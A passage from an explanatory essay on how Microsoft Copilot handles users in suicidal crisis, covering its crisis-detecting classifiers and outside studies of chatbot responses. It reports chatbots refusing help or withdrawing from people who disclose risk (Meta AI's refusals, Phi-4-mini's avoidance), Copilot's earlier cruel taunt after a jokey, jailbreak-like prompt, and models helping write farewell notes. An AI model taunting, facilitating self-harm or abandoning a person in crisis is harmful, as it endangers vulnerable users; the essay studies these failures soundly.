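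However, Microsoft made Prompt Shields for developers building their own assistants in Azure AI Studio, part of its cloud service. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2024), published that May, lists it among the tools "our customers can use". Neither that passage nor Davalos's article mentions whether Copilot used it. Copilot may have, since Bird had already called Microsoft's filtering technology essential to releasing chat in Bing. But the announcement alone isn't evidence that Microsoft changed Copilot.

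In another passage of the same report, Microsoft wrote that it had recently expanded its red teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail, to include risks involving "non-adversarial users". Someone who sincerely asks Copilot whether to end their life is such a user. But the passage is about the company's testing in general, and its only example of the newer risks is stereotyping.

### The crisis detector

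Microsoft's transparency note for Copilot, dated 10 November 2026, explicitly describes a crisis detector (Microsoft, 2026). Copilot first runs each user message, along with the conversation history and system message, through several classifiers. If the message passes, the system determines whether to search the web and which language model to use. The models come from Microsoft, OpenAI and other developers. More classifiers then check the model's output.

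Microsoft trained classifiers to recognize language that may indicate the user intends suicide or self-harm. When they detect it, the system "disengages from the conversation", provides crisis resources such as the 988 lifeline in the United States, and encourages the user to seek professional help. The note doesn't make clear whether the user can continue in the same chat afterwards.

This improves on what Fraser and Roach saw, because showing the helpline no longer depends on what the language model writes. If the crisis message is fixed text, as the description suggests, it also can't start kindly and then become cruel.

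Microsoft doesn't say when it added the detector. Microsoft may have added it in response to Fraser's exchange, or much later for other reasons. An early version could also have been running in February 2024, in which case it missed his question.

Microsoft admits that its safeguards may occasionally fail. It describes testing Copilot for risks such as jailbreaks and harmful content. People score the first results of each new test, and language models score later ones. But the note contains no results, so readers can't tell how many people at risk the detector misses, or how many others it cuts off by mistake. The note also covers only people signed in with personal accounts. Microsoft has a separate document for work and school accounts.

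The note also makes it harder to argue that a person who confides in Copilot isn't using it "as intended". Microsoft's list of intended uses includes chats in which people ask follow-up questions and "receive support across a wide variety of topics". The company advises people to write in natural, conversational language. It warns that Copilot can't replace professional help, but adds that people can use it to find crisis or mental health resources nearby.

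### Fraser's conversation under the 2026 design

If Fraser had the same conversation with Copilot now, his opening request about emojis would probably reach the model, because nothing in it suggests suicide. A jailbreak filter might block the Joker message. When he asked whether he should "end it all", the crisis detector should recognize the phrase as a common way of talking about suicide. Copilot would then show a helpline instead of a reply written by the model.

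It could still go wrong, because "end it all" can also refer to a job or a relationship, and Fraser asked a question without stating an intention. *Between Help and Harm* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez, 2026) tested how five language models replied to 2,046 messages, most written by people who appeared to be in a mental health crisis. Several of the models were generally reliable when the crisis was explicit, but all five handled indirect or ambiguous signs poorly. The study did not test Copilot, and a classifier trained for this one task might do better. But it has to interpret the same kinds of messages, and someone who writes only that they are a burden to everyone may be at serious risk.

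Fraser's earlier messages could also affect the result, because the classifiers receive the conversation history. This might help them detect that someone's mood is getting worse. In his case, though, the history would include a prankster, a Batman villain and more than two dozen unrelated questions, which might make his question look like part of a game. Microsoft doesn't explain how much weight the history gets.

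If the detector missed the question, the classifiers that check the model's output would be the last protection. They would have to flag "Maybe you don't have anything to live for" quickly, even though it came after a paragraph of reassurance. In 404 Media's example from the earlier Copilot, most of a definition was on the screen before it disappeared, and a person in crisis could read a cruel sentence in that time.

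A detector that looks for suicidal intent would have had nothing to detect in the Reddit user's conversation, because that user described a health condition and never mentioned suicide. To prevent a similar reply, Microsoft would need a better model, a jailbreak filter that recognized the emoji request, or an output check that detected the contempt.

### What outside tests suggest

A company's description of a safeguard is weak evidence that the safeguard works. In August 2026 OpenAI announced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers that would notify parents about dangerous chats. According to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm and disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to parents, and no alerts arrived. Copilot's detector may be much more reliable, but only tests could show whether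 it is.

On 31 August 2026, Transluce, a San Francisco nonprofit that studies AI behavior, published the largest recent study of how AI models respond to people in crisis. The study simulated more than 50,000 conversations between 157 artificial users and 77 versions of models from eight developers. Automated judges scored the conversations for 14 behaviors, which Transluce had defined with more than 30 clinical experts. The study didn't include Copilot, and Microsoft isn't among the developers it lists, but the results are relevant to Copilot because it uses models from OpenAI and other companies. One of those models would answer if the crisis detector missed a message.

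Transluce found that the newer models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide, and that they connected users with human support much more often than older models did. Even the oldest models in the study, from May 2024, came out after Fraser's exchange, so a current model should be far less likely to give a reply like the one he got.

The newer models still had trouble when a user presented their situation as a task. They would help with creative writing about suicide even when details suggested the user was writing about themselves, and a few helped with farewell notes. Axios' *Study: Chatbots are getting better at identifying suicide risk* adds that helpful and harmful content increasingly appeared in the same response. A model might urge someone to seek support and then supply the material they had asked for. Copilot's reply to Fraser also mixed helpful and harmful content, but the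 harmful part was a taunt he hadn't requested.

If Copilot's detector recognizes the risk, the model doesn't write a reply, so a helpline number can't appear above a harmful story. But people who present their distress as fiction are among those a detector is most likely to miss.

Transluce also compared consumer chatbots from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind with the versions they offer to developers, using special access the companies provided. Apart from banners showing crisis resources, the consumer versions were not generally safer. Microsoft may have done more with Copilot, but it can't assume that putting a model in a consumer product makes the model safer.

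A separate detector could also help when a model recognizes a crisis but fails to act on it, which happens often. *DistressBench* (2026) tested 25 leading models on 718 conversations written by clinicians and crisis counselors. Even when a model met every criterion for recognizing the crisis, it missed at least one required resource step, such as naming a particular crisis service, 35.3% of the time. A program could show a helpline every time it detects a risk, although the standard message may leave out something a particular person needs.

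The helpline also has to be one the person can use. *Chatbots are struggling with suicide hotline numbers*, Hart's December 2025 article for The Verge, describes a test he ran in London. He told several chatbots that he was having thoughts of hurting himself and asked for a crisis line. ChatGPT and Gemini gave accurate British numbers at once. Claude, DeepSeek and Character.AI pointed him to American lines, Meta AI repeatedly refused to help, and the companion app Replika ignored what he had said. Meta later told him that its refusals were due to a technical glitch that it had fixed.

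Hart doesn't name Copilot among the chatbots tested. It comes up only in a remark by Pooja Saini, a professor of suicide and self-harm prevention in Liverpool, who said that Copilot and DeepSeek gave a very useful list of local resources when told to look in that city. But the user had to supply the location, and Ashleigh Golden, a Stanford professor and chief clinical officer at a health technology company, told Hart that people in acute distress may not be able to troubleshoot and may give up. Microsoft's transparency note gives only the American lifeline as an example and doesn't explain how Copilot chooses a number in other countries.

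Microsoft has the expertise to test all this. *New audit framework finds AI chatbots reinforce mental health risk patterns* (Becker's Behavioral Health) reports that Microsoft AI researchers helped develop SIM-VAIL, an automated audit that simulates users with conditions such as depression and psychosis. The team used it on nine chatbots in 810 conversations of up to 10 turns, and found that risk tended to build up over several turns. A similar audit could include the emoji request, or a user who jokes for a while before asking about suicide.

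### Should Copilot break off the conversation?

Breaking off is the cautious choice because once the model stops writing, it can't taunt the user, agree that their situation is hopeless or help with a farewell note. Google has a similar policy for Gemini, according to *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), a guide written for the nonprofit Partnership on AI. Search engines have also shown crisis numbers for more than a decade.

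But people can form a bond with a chatbot in a way they can't with a list of search results. Saltz and Leibowicz argue that cutting off a conversation can amount to abandoning someone in a crisis and may itself be harmful. They also write that a chatbot that stops and displays a helpline number isn't necessarily giving adequate support by clinical standards. Some people avoid helplines because they fear being forced into a psychiatric hospital. If Copilot gives only a helpline number, those people may have no help they are willing to use.

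Sentio University's *An AI Chatbot Withdrew as Users Disclosed More Suicide Risk* makes the same objection, based on an experiment. In July 2025, 43 therapists and trainees played fictional clients who told a chatbot about one risk factor after another, such as hopelessness or an earlier suicide attempt, and then assessed its 829 replies. The chatbot nearly always expressed empathy and encouraged the client to reach out to someone, but it invited them to keep talking in only 14% of replies. It was about one-sixth as likely to do so after the seventh disclosure as after the first. Sentio University concludes that "withdrawal is also a failure", since someone who has just disclosed something painful may take it as rejection.

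The study tested one openly available model, OLMo-2-32b, on five of the 5,040 possible orders of the disclosures. It measured how well the replies matched clinical guidelines, not what happened to real users. OLMo also kept replying, whereas Copilot is designed to break off the conversation. So the result can't show that Copilot's approach harms people, although the objection applies more strongly to Copilot because it withdraws further.

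A cutoff also affects people who aren't in danger, such as a student writing about suicide prevention or someone worried about a friend. In FOX 10 Phoenix's *Study warns AI chatbots may mishandle suicide-related questions*, Ateev Mehrotra of Brown University imagines cautious lawyers telling a chatbot company not to answer anything containing the word suicide, and says "that's not what we want". Microsoft's detector looks for signs of intent, so it should be more selective than a ban on the word.

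But simply telling a model to keep talking may not be safer. *Risk and Refusal* (Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on social media posts in which people disclosed suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Of the eight, Microsoft's small model Phi-4-mini avoided engaging most often, in 21% to 28% of cases depending on the set of posts. The researchers then altered the internal activity of Phi-4-mini and a Llama model to make them refuse less. The models engaged more, but their replies weren't reliably safer, and some were riskier. Telling models that a post expressed suicidal thoughts had similar effects.

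Goel and colleagues found that instructions written with clinicians worked better, consistently reducing both refusals and risky replies. The instructions told the model to acknowledge what the person had disclosed, check whether they were safe and help them find support, with more urgent steps for more serious cases. A language model scored the replies, so the exact figures should be treated with some caution. Still, the results suggest that Microsoft could use its detector to switch Copilot to a careful crisis protocol instead of ending the conversation.

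Such a protocol would aim to get the person to human help. Clinicians call it a "warm handoff" when they connect a patient to the next source of care themselves instead of just giving them a number. Saltz and Leibowicz cite research in which this worked significantly better than electronic referrals for adolescents with depression and anxiety. They knew of no AI company that connected users at risk of suicide directly to a person. A chatbot could at least ask a couple of questions to work out which resources would suit the user, as Saini suggested to Hart. It could then stay in the conversation while the user made contact.

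Continuing a conversation about suicide also carries risk, because safeguards can weaken as the conversation gets longer. Whether Copilot should end the conversation therefore depends on how reliable its models are. Newer models rarely encourage suicide, and a clinical protocol can make their replies safer, so the case for ending these conversations is weaker than it was in 2024.
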